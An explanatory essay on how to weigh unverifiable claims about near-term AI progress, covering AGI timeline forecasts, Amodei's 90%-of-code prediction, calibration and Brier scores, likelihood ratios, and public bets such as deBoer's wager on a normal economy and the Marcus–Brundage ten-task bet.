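# How to weigh claims about near-term AI progress that cannot yet be checked

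## Why some claims about AI progress are hard to test

An AI forecast is a claim about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do by a future date, or how those abilities will affect jobs, incomes and security. Most current forecasts are about large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can now write software, answer expert questions and work through long tasks with little supervision. Many concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means a system that can do most paid work at least as well as people.

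Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive differ by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found central estimates in the 2030s from prediction markets and from models that project computing power. The latest large survey of AI researchers had a median answer of 2047 for a closely related milestone, and some heads of leading laboratories expected AGI within one to four years. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027. The term means roughly an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The essayist Freddie deBoer argues in *The Rage of the AI Guy* that the best bet is that tomorrow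 will be more or less like today.

### Who makes the claims

Company leaders such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI run firms that build the leading models, so they see the most evidence but also have a large financial stake in what other people believe. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2027 estimate, became widely known in April 2025 for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within about two years. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that donations fund METR and that it takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks the field's progress partly through an index. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the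 start of an AI acceleration?* explains that the index combines 37 benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) into one number. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that collects experts' predictions about AI over time, and published the first results in November 2025.

Among sceptics, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is so prominent that the journalist Casey Newton blamed him for inspiring the whole movement. Riley (2024) rejects that account in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* DeBoer says "Show me" to the optimists, asking them to point to changes that have already happened.

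### Five obstacles to checking

Some claims about AI are easy to check. If a company reports a score on a public test, somebody else can run the test. The claims below can't be checked this way, and the reasons matter because they call for different remedies. For example, we can eventually check a claim about 2028 by waiting, but waiting won't help if nobody has defined the claim's terms.

**The date is far off.** The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that OpenAI has said it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. In December 2026 that date is fifteen months away, and learning in 2028 that the target was missed would be little help to anyone who relied on it in 2026. Over a long wait, people can also forget what they predicted. Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, observed that many people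 with confident opinions about AI's future would have been just as confident five years earlier, and wrong. To address this, Carlini wrote a questionnaire of about 30 forecasts, with an email every January from 2026 to 2030 to remind people of their answers.

**The terms have no agreed meaning.** "AGI" is the usual example. Kling's *AI and the Economy* quotes DeBoer's complaint that nobody has defined the word scientifically and that it lets people move the goalposts. The survey with the 2047 median gave that date for machines that outperform humans at every task. Its median for "full automation of labor" was 2116, 69 years later, and in conversation either date could pass for a forecast of AGI. Sceptics can be just as vague. Carlini contrasts "AIs can never reason", which nothing could refute, with the claim that no AI will ever beat a human at Go, which a single match could refute.

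**The evidence is private.** METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore cannot rerun the analysis, even though the claim is about the present and its terms are fairly clear.

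**The available measurement doesn't match the claim.** In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's developers produced on average eight times as much code as before the company had coding agents. That figure exists because lines of code are easy to count. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic itself called it almost certainly an overstatement of the true gain in productivity. When the company surveyed 130 employees in March, their median estimate of the boost from one model was fourfold, and Anthropic thought the real figure was a bit lower still.

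The same problem affects METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that it measures performance on benchmark tasks and overstates what AI can do in messier real work. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), who use the measure in their forecasts, wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what time horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one would.

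**The claim depends on a condition.** The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Amodei had called for such a slowdown two months earlier. If the companies do slow down and 2027 passes without the milestone, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong. The condition is reasonable in a forecast of where the technology is heading if people leave it alone, but it also gives the forecasters an excuse if the milestone doesn't arrive, so a reader needs to know how likely the condition is to hold. Suppose the chance of the milestone is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of no slowdown is 70%. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. Two people who agree on all these estimates could still quote different figures, 60% if they assume no slowdown and 45% if they don't.

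A single claim can face several of these obstacles. The 2027 forecast is about a future date and depends on a condition, and companies hold much of the evidence for it. Its definition also relies on a choice that no company is likely to face, between a staff made up only of AI systems and a team of the best people working without AI.

### Why people cannot simply wait

Investors, governments and workers have to act before claims about AI progress can be checked. When METR published its findings on November 5, 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in what NDTV said could be the largest offering ever. Nobody can price those shares without some view of how fast AI will improve, and declining to buy them also implies a view. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how lawmakers are already shaping requirements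 for independent audits of AI companies. How urgent those rules are depends on forecasts that nobody can yet verify. deBoer's cautionary example for workers and students is the Human Genome Project. People strongly urged college students to plan whole careers around it because they expected it to remake economic life soon. The students had to choose before they could know the results, which in deBoer's view were notoriously underwhelming.

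Sarma and colleagues compare the problem to defence planning, where planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable it is. Similarly, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it collapses when the crucial events come later. Planning this way makes the forecast less important, but the probabilities still matter because preparation takes money and attention, and a government that prepared equally for every possibility couldn't prepare well for any of them.

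### Probabilities, medians and modes

A probability forecast attaches a number to a claim, such as a 30% chance that an event happens by a given date. With numbers, readers can see differences that words hide, and can sometimes see that a difference is small. Lifland and colleagues call a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 likely. Zvi disagrees and puts it under 50%, "but not so far under". Their probabilities might be 55% and 45%, even though their verdicts are opposite in words, and two people that close together would make much the same preparations.

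When the question is *when* something will happen, a forecaster spreads the probability over many years. There are two common ways to boil that spread down to one date. The mode is the single most likely year. The median is the date by which the chance reaches 50%. An invented forecast shows how far apart they can be:

| Year of arrival | Chance in that year | Chance by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
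| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 8% | 53% |
| Later, or never | 47% | |

The mode is 2027, the year with the highest probability, and the median is in 2030. Someone who holds this forecast can truthfully say both that 2027 is the most likely year and that the event will probably not happen by the end of 2029.

Real forecasts of AI often have this lopsided shape, because progress could stall for decades but a future milestone cannot arrive before today. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published alongside AI 2027, estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that does any coding task its best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. The medians were 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for a group of professional forecasters, but every model behind them had 2027 among the most likely years. The AI Futures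 Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the *Guardian* and other newspapers had compared its old modal year with its newer medians, which made its change of mind look bigger than it was. There was still a real change, as Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 to 2035 between April 2025 and January 2026.

A single date also hides how unsure the forecaster is. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two dates instead, each with a probability. Its example, from AI Impacts' survey of experts, is a 20% chance that full automation is feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

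### Base rates

A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past, used as a starting estimate. If people had predicted that each of 20 technologies would transform the economy within ten years, and 2 had done so, the estimate for a new technology with the same prediction would start at 10%. Details about the new technology can then raise or lower that estimate.

DeBoer's case against the optimists rests largely on past predictions that failed. He lists religious and political movements that expected the world to change utterly, adds the Human Genome Project, and asks why the AI forecasters should be the exception. The list is a good reason to be less confident, but it doesn't establish a failure rate, because that would also require counting the predictions that came true. DeBoer's own essay names some successes, since the car and electric light visibly changed the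 United States within a few decades. The rate depends just as much on which predictions are used for comparison. It is close to zero for prophecies of a new age but high for predictions that AI will soon master a leading benchmark, since Sarma and colleagues report that such tests often reach saturation, the point where top scores leave no room to improve, within two years of release. The prediction of a superhuman AI researcher has something in common with both groups, so a reasonable starting estimate lies somewhere between their rates, and anyone who offers a single base rate for it should say which group it came from and why.

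### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely the probabilities someone states match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls things 80% likely, about 80% of them happen. Carlini's questionnaire also tests calibration with ranges. Respondents give a low and a high figure that they are 90% sure will contain the answer, so about nine in ten of a well-calibrated person's ranges should contain it.

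One forecast can never show whether somebody is well calibrated, and ten are hardly enough. A perfectly calibrated person who makes ten separate forecasts at 80% will see six or fewer come true about one time in eight, just by chance. This is a serious problem for AI because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, few of the forecasts that matter have reached their dates. Forecasts can also be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a weather forecaster could say "30%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated, but this wouldn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

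The Brier score takes account of both faults. For a single forecast it is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all their forecasts. Someone who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a forecast of 99% for something that fails to happen scores 0.98.

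The formula also gives people their best expected score when they state the probability they believe. Suppose someone believes an event has an 80% chance. If they say 80%, their expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If they exaggerate to 100% or play safe with 60%, it worsens to 0.20. Comparisons are fair only when people answer the same questions, because anyone can get an excellent score on easy ones, such as whether the sun will rise.

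### Changing a belief by the right amount

New evidence should move a belief, and the likelihood ratio says how far. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To use it, turn the starting probability into odds, multiply by the ratio, and turn the result back:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A 10% probability that a claim is true is the same as odds of 1 to 9. If the evidence is three times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds become 3 to 9, which is 3 chances in 12, or 25%.

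Someone who would raise their estimate that a claim is true on seeing a result has to lower it if they look for the result and don't find it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are true, and a certain kind of evidence turns up for 60% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. It then turns up for 60 true claims and 180 false ones, so a claim with this evidence has a 25% chance of being true. The evidence is missing for 40 true claims and 720 false ones, so a claim without it has about a 5% chance of being true, down from 10% before anyone looked.

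How much a surprising result counts against a model depends on the probability a rival model gave it. Less than three months before METR's findings, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues now infer from them. If the model had given the speed-up 4% and a rival had given it 20%, the evidence would favour the rival by five to one. If the rival had given it 2%, the evidence would favour the original model, even though the result surprised its makers.

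Likelihood ratios can be multiplied when the pieces of evidence are independent. Two separate findings, each three times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, take a 10% belief to 25% and then to 50%. The ratios for two newspaper stories about the same METR report should not be multiplied, because the second story would have appeared whether or not the claim was true. Zvi similarly complains that people who changed their forecasts after reading METR's report should have done so already if they believed Anthropic and OpenAI, which had been describing their own internal pace for months. For a reader who had dismissed those statements as marketing, the report deserved more weight, because METR had examined data that the companies' critics had never seen.

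## Stating a claim so that it can be checked, and betting on it

Nobody could disprove the claim that AI will soon be good at video games, because it leaves open which AI, which games, how good and how soon. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) states a version that can be checked, giving an 80% chance that by the end of 2026 an AI will play Pokémon, or a game about as hard, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. The AI must have no special training for the game and use only a generic scaffold (the software that connects a model to its task). Without those restrictions, a company could make the forecast come true by building a system just for Pokémon, which would show little about AI in general.

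### Writing the rules

Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether a forecast came true. A loose claim about programming becomes checkable one detail at a time:

| Detail added | The claim so far |
|---|---|
| None | AI will soon do most programming. |
| System | Language models, and agents built on them, will soon do most programming. |
| Task | They will soon write most of the lines that Anthropic's staff merge into the company's codebase. |
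| Threshold | They will soon write at least 90% of those lines. |
| Date | They will write at least 90% of the lines merged in September 2025. |
| Source of data | The company's own records of each change will supply the count. |
| Judge | A named outsider will check the count and settle disputes. |

Each detail removes an excuse someone could use later. The last two are easy to forget because people who agree on what a claim means tend to assume they will also agree on whether it came true.

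In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill, the economist Benjamin Moll and three other people negotiated a bet in public on X. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out their terms. MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted US output per person grows by at least 15% within a year at any point up to the end of 2033. The parties named the government data series they will use. They measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession doesn't count, and they count only humans in the population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems. If growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, they will use the government's third estimate for that quarter, and later revisions won't change the result.

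The terms of the bet have two gaps. Nobody has yet chosen an arbiter to settle disputes, and 15% growth from any cause would trigger the payout, even though the bet is about AI. The second gap probably matters little, since growth in ordinary booms is far below 15%.

### The forecast that AI would write 90% of code

Dario Amodei's best-known forecast had a threshold and a date but almost none of the other details. On March 10, 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said "I think we'll be there in three to six months", so the deadline fell between June 10 and September 10. He added that after a year "we may be in a world" where AI wrote practically all of it. He said programmers would still decide what to build, how to design it and whether the design was secure.

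Within days, a caption in Fortune (2025) omitted the "may" from the second half of the forecast. Amodei was reported as saying that AI would be writing all code by the same time next year, although the article itself quoted the original wording.

"The code" could mean code at Anthropic or code everywhere. It could mean the lines that programmers merge into a shared codebase, or everything an AI writes that proves useful, including scripts that somebody runs once and throws away. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from October 2025, estimated the share at Anthropic under several of these readings, partly from private conversations with employees. The company later published its own count in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, while The Decoder reported its leaders' estimate of the broader share. Fortune (2026) collected figures from elsewhere. The verdict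 depends on the reading and on when somebody asks:

| Reading | Around the deadline | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Merged lines, all of Anthropic | False: about 50% (Redwood Research, October 2025) | Apparently still short: over 80% in May 2026 (Anthropic) |
| All useful code at Anthropic | Possibly true: closer to 90% than to 50% (Redwood Research) | True: over 90% in mid-2026 (The Decoder) |
| Merged lines, some Anthropic teams | True: about 90% on a minority of teams (Redwood Research) | |
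| Code at all companies | False: about 30% at Microsoft in April 2025 (Fortune) | False: about 29% of US Python functions on the code-sharing site GitHub, in a study from January 2026 (Fortune) |

Amodei interpreted the forecast generously. He told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies Anthropic works with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research concluded that people shouldn't put much trust in his offhand statements, even about simple facts at his own company, and suggested that Anthropic publish the number and explain how it was measured.

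Critics also had a preferred reading. In February 2026, deBoer wrote in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* that no serious person believed AI was producing a majority of code. The figures from Microsoft and GitHub support him if he meant all code, but he was probably wrong if he meant Anthropic's code, since AI was already producing around half of it four months earlier.

Redwood Research treated Amodei's forecast as a 65% chance that AI would write 90% of merged lines at Anthropic within six months, which leaves 35% for what actually happened. A rival who had given that outcome 75% would come out ahead by a likelihood ratio of about two, a real but modest loss for Amodei. Before February 2025 AI's share was in the low single digits, so a forecast of no change would have missed the October figure by about 45 percentage points, while Amodei missed it by about 40. By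 May 2026 the forecast of no change was wrong by more than 75 points, and Amodei's figure was at most 10 points too high. Amodei was wrong about the date, but anybody who took his miss as proof that AI would not write most of Anthropic's code made a more important mistake.

### What counts as AGI

With code, people at least agreed on what they were counting, but they don't agree on what AGI means, so they can look at the same systems and reach opposite conclusions. R&D World collected three such conclusions in 2026. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had already been achieved. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said he was "70 to 80% there". Gary Marcus said society was betting a trillion dollars on the mistaken premise that AGI was close.

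Huang's test was whether an AI agent could create an app that goes viral and is briefly worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. Brockman had in mind an AI that can do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer and meets a minimum standard on all of them. Marcus thinks language models imitate intelligence and often fail outside the material they were trained on. He also doubts a single general system is the right goal now.

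Brockman and Marcus hardly disagree about what current models do. Brockman said they were superhuman at many tasks but still struggled with some very basic ones, and Marcus's talk was full of examples of those basic failures. A single spectacular success would satisfy Huang's definition, so failures elsewhere don't count against it. Brockman's definition depends on the weakest performances, and Marcus treats those failures as evidence that the whole approach is wrong. No new test result would settle their disagreement, because the three men would still be applying different criteria. Brockman also didn't say what his percentage measures. It could be the share of tasks AI can do, the share of the research that is finished, or his confidence.

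The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, is more specific. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander (2026) defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. This forecast has a threshold and dates, but it would still be hard to judge whether an AI is intelligent enough for a job that no employer has given it. Victor Taelin, a programmer, defined AGI as a program that could prove theorems as competently as he could in a proof assistant, which is software that checks each logical step. *2025 in AI predictions* could therefore mark his forecast of AGI by the end of 2025 as false. But many people would not call such a program AGI, and a definition that is easy to check is often too narrow to capture what people were arguing about.

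The practical remedy is to replace the word with the speaker's definition. Few people would confuse "An AI agent could make a hit app" with "AI can do almost anything on a computer", and both claims can be true or false without contradicting each other.

### What betting odds reveal

A bet forces two people to agree on resolution criteria, because neither will risk money on terms the other can reinterpret. The odds also show something about what each side believes. A bet breaks even, on average, at this probability:

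break-even probability = amount risked ÷ (amount risked + amount to be won)

Someone who risks $5 to win $10 needs at least a 5 in 15 chance of winning, or one in three, to break even. In the growth bet, MacAskill risks $10,000 to win $40,000, so he should accept only if he thinks the chance of 15% growth is above 20%, and Moll should accept only if he thinks it is below that.

The odds give only a lower limit on how likely MacAskill thinks explosive growth is. He would take the same bet whether he thought the chance was 25% or 90%, so it would be a mistake to report that he thinks it is 20%.

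### deBoer's wager on a normal economy

In February 2026 deBoer, who usually asks optimists to show him effects instead of predicting them, offered Alexander a $5,000 bet that the US economy would still be "normal" on February 14, 2029. Kling quotes his reason for betting on economic statistics, which is that they are more or less objective. He defined "normal" with 17 conditions and would lose if even one of them failed. Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, gave each condition its own odds in Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal" in each of the following ways*. By April 2026 they stood as follows:

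| Condition on February 14, 2029 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Unemployment is no higher than 18% | 89% |
| At least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 are in the labour force | 87% |
| No occupational category has lost half its jobs | 71% |
| Real GDP is no more than 30% below or 35% above its 2026 level | 86% |
| Productivity has not grown over 8% in any year or 20% in three | 78% |
| The S&P 500 share index is no more than 60% below or 225% above its 2026 level | 87% |
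| Inflation has averaged between −2% and 18% a year | 89% |
| The median Fortune 500 profit margin is between 2% and 35% | 88% |
| The five largest companies make up no more than 65% of the S&P 500 | 91% |
| Jobs in professional and business services are down by no more than 35% | 87% |
| Jobs for developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers are down by no more than 45% | 85% |
| Real median pay in computing and mathematics is down by no more than 60% | 92% |
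| Graduates still earn at least 30% more than people with only high school | 87% |
| The Gini coefficient, a 0-to-1 measure of inequality, is below 0.60 | 92% |
| The top 1% receive less than 35% of income | 85% |
| The top 0.1% own less than 30% of wealth | 87% |
| Median household income is down by no more than 40% relative to the mean | 89% |

Almost every condition looks safe on its own, but deBoer's chance of winning the whole bet was much lower. Traders in a separate Manifold market, *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, put it at 60% on February 18 and 61% five days later. Kling independently guessed about 60%.

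The chance that all 17 conditions hold can't be higher than the chance that the least likely one does. If the job-category condition has a 71% chance of holding, the full set has at most a 71% chance. How far below that it falls depends on whether the conditions tend to fail together. Suppose each had a 97% chance of holding. If they were independent, the chance that all of them held would be 0.97 to the 17th power, or about 60%. If a single upheaval would break all of them and nothing else would break any, the chance would be 97%.

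Multiplying the 17 April prices together gives 8%, but traders priced the full bet at 60%, so they evidently thought that most of the conditions would hold or fail together. That makes sense, because an economy that AI had transformed enough to push unemployment above 18% would probably break several other limits as well.

Many readers thought the condition on job categories was deBoer's weak point, because he hadn't said how broad a category was. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the figures, sorts jobs into broad groups and then into hundreds of narrow occupations. One trader on Manifold noted that the largest change the Bureau expects in any broad group between 2024 and 2034 is a rise of about 12%, although its past projections have missed badly. Another pointed to interpreters and translators, a narrow occupation that AI already threatens. If there are 800 narrow occupations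 and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing half its jobs, the chance that at least one does is about 33%. DeBoer could easily lose on this condition while the rest of the economy carried on as usual. For that reason, a reader in zeshen's *Shortform* took deBoer's side on every condition except this one.

Alexander declined the three-year version. *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (precariatmusings, 2026) quotes him as saying that his median for AGI was the early 2030s, large economic effects might take a few more years, and he would make the same bet for 2036. According to TBPN's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), deBoer saw this as a familiar retreat from an extravagant claim to a safer one.

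That is unfair to Alexander. If each side put up $5,000, he would need to think it more likely than not that a condition would fail by February 2029. His forecast in June implied a roughly 30% chance that AGI would exist by then, before allowing any time for it to affect the economy. The complaint better fits people like Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, whom Precariatmusings also quotes. He said in the same week that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, and somebody who believed that should have been happy to bet on 2029.

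Alexander and deBoer could also have kept the date and changed the odds. If Alexander had thought there was a 40% chance that a condition would fail, he would have expected to profit from risking $5,000 to win more than $7,500.

### Marcus, Brundage and the ten tasks

Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on what AI can do instead of on its effects. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks on December 30, 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027:

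1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain the plot and characters.
2. Do the same with a new novel.
3. Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality, with no invented facts.
4. Master almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
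7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same terms.
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same terms.
10. Translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

A panel that both men accept will judge the result. They allow roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work for each task, and the winning AI can't be ten completely separate systems. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the last task, they made it easier and more precise. The AI now has to handle only proofs that rest on ideas in existing formal libraries, or on ideas that take little extra reading. It will be tested on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and must get them all right.

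Brundage can miss at most two tasks. If AI fails to produce the Pulitzer-calibre books, the Oscar-calibre screenplay and the Nobel-calibre discovery, he loses even if it does everything else perfectly. So the result could depend on what the judges think of a novel or a film script, which they can't assess by counting lines or proofs.

Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if he loses, and Brundage will give $20,000. To break even, Brundage needs at least a 91% chance of winning, while Marcus needs only 9%. The two men rightly warn readers not to infer that Marcus lacks confidence, since someone certain of winning would also accept ten-to-one odds in his favour. The money is a weak incentive because both have promised to donate their own stake whoever wins. In January 2025, forecasters in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance, though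 that estimate is now old for such a fast-moving field.

With almost 13 months left, each side can point to evidence. In 2025 Marcus predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. His forecast applied to a single system, a stricter test than the bet's, so it doesn't show how many tasks Brundage had already won. In the talk that R&D World covered, Marcus still stressed how often models make elementary mistakes.

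Brundage's case looks stronger on code and research than it did when he signed. Anthropic reports that in May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks, as judged by another copy of Claude, up 50 percentage points in six months. But the bet requires long programs with no bugs at all. In an Anthropic experiment from April 2026, AI agents worked on getting a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of a measured performance gap, while two human researchers closed about 23% after a week's work. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but humans had picked the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models, so it falls short of a Nobel-calibre discovery with little human involvement.

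Before he found Brundage, Marcus offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 in 2022 over whether AGI would arrive by 2029, and $1 million in 2024 over Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Musk accepted neither offer. This is weak evidence about his beliefs, because a man that rich and busy would probably ignore such an offer whether or not he expected to win. But without agreed terms for judging Musk's forecast, *2025 in AI predictions* could only call it "mostly false", and added that AI's uneven abilities made it difficult to evaluate.

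### What a bet cannot show

**Money is tied up for years.** A Manifold trader who bought a condition at 92% in April 2026 would earn about 9% by February 2029 if it held, or 3% a year. Traders with better uses for their money have little reason to push the price up to 99%, even if they think that is the right probability. This may be why so many of deBoer's safest conditions sat near 90%, though one trader thought that, apart from the job categories, none had more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The growth bet avoids the problem because nobody hands over money until the bet is settled, but the winners must trust the losers to pay in 2034.

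**The size of a stake depends on wealth.** Andrew Ho put up $200,000 against explosive growth and Moll put up $40,000. They accepted the same odds, so the larger stake doesn't show that Ho is five times as sure. Someone with good judgement but no savings can't bet at all.

**Winning may be worthless.** Someone who expects AI to kill everyone can't collect a bet after that happens. The economist Bryan Caplan describes a solution in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, about his bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects that outcome. Caplan, the optimist, pays first and gets back a larger sum if humans are still living on the Earth's surface on January 1, 2030. If the optimist pays $100 now and would get back $200, the pessimist breaks even at a 50% chance of doom, ignoring interest. Good outcomes create a milder version of the problem. An extra $40,000 would matter less to MacAskill in a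 country that had become enormously rich, so he might reasonably demand better odds than his beliefs alone would require, though his winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks.

**A bet about AI may need a trusted judge.** In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a bet that runs to the end of 2044. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, wins $5,000 if world output in any year reaches four times its 2024 level or falls to half of it, and otherwise pays $1,000. Fourfold growth over 20 years is about 7% a year. Caplan and Karnofsky worried that official statistics might miss some production, such as factories that AI systems run in space for their own purposes, so they made Caplan the judge of what is plausible. Because Caplan is also one of the bettors, this works only if Karnofsky trusts him, which he does.

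**A bet's threshold can miss the disagreement it was meant to settle.** In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (a different Marcus) defined a crash as at least two of three events happening by the end of 2026: OpenAI's annual revenue being below $1.6 billion in 2025 or 2026, Anthropic's being below $400 million, and Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue dropping below $8.5 billion. OpenAI took in $13.1 billion in 2025. A commenter worked out that both AI companies had probably passed their limits for both years by early 2026, which would make a "crash" impossible under the rules however far share prices fell.

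People who agree about AI can also take different sides of a bet on an economic threshold, and people who disagree can take the same side. In *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$*, Grilo (2025) bet that US unemployment would average less than 8% in 2027, because he thinks of AI as a normal technology. Thomas Kwa said he would probably take the same side, but he was reasoning about a world in which AGI creates an economic boom. He argued that people who lost their jobs could find others during the boom, and that robots would not be ready in time to take those jobs too.

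DeBoer's limits are so wide that his victory would settle very little. He would win with unemployment at 17%, which almost everyone would call a disaster. He set the limit at 18% partly because, as he explained in a comment on Kling's post, unemployment had hit 15% a few years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI, and he didn't want to lose the bet to another such shock. Kling gives him a 60% chance of winning but rejects his scepticism, and expects many or all of the limits to be broken within six to eight years. Suppose a committed sceptic gives deBoer a 95% chance. If deBoer wins, the result favours the sceptic over Kling by 95 to 60, a likelihood ratio of only 1.6. If he loses, it favours Kling by 40 to 5, or eight to one, but that evidence would be much weaker if he lost only because jobs for translators collapsed.

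Before betting, two people can spot this problem by each writing down the probability that the proposed terms will be met. If their probabilities are close, they can change the threshold or the date until they clearly disagree. Alexander and deBoer might have done better with a threshold for employment in a few large white-collar occupations, set close enough to normal levels that they expected different results by 2029.

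## What each side accepts as evidence

Two people can agree on exactly how to settle a claim in 2029 and still disagree about whether to believe it in 2026. DeBoer wants to see effects that have already happened. Marcus wants to see AI cope with unfamiliar situations, and high test scores don't persuade him. Many optimists expect a steady trend to continue unless somebody explains what will stop it. They all disagree about what to believe, mostly because they start from different assumptions. People who fear a catastrophe often argue instead about what to do. They think a modest chance of disaster is enough reason to take precautions, and a person could agree with that while still thinking disaster unlikely.

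### Show, don't tell

DeBoer will take extreme claims about AI seriously when someone can show him the effects now, but not while they are still predictions. He puts the burden of proof on whoever makes an extraordinary claim, such as that AI will create an economy without work or that machines will launch nuclear weapons to get rid of people. Until someone meets that burden, he assumes that "tomorrow will be mostly like today".

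This works well for claims about the present. If an executive says AI writes most of a company's code, people should ask to see the count. It also guards against vivid stories, which can make a scenario feel likely without giving evidence for it. But nobody can show the future now, including deBoer. His assumption about tomorrow is also a prediction, and he did what he tells the optimists not to do when he offered a wager on a normal economy in 2029. He needs a reason to think his prediction is better than theirs.

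When nobody meets the burden of proof, a claim keeps the probability it started with rather than becoming false, so that starting probability matters a lot.

### How special the present is

*The Temporal Copernican Principle* (deBoer, 2024) argues for a very low starting point. Copernicus denied that the Earth was the centre of the universe, and deBoer thinks people should likewise assume that their own time isn't special. If humanity lasts 300,000 years and a person lives for 100, one lifetime covers about 0.03% of history (deBoer mistakenly wrote 0.33%), so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the most important period fell within it. He accepts that this could happen but would want extraordinary evidence, because people naturally overrate their own era.

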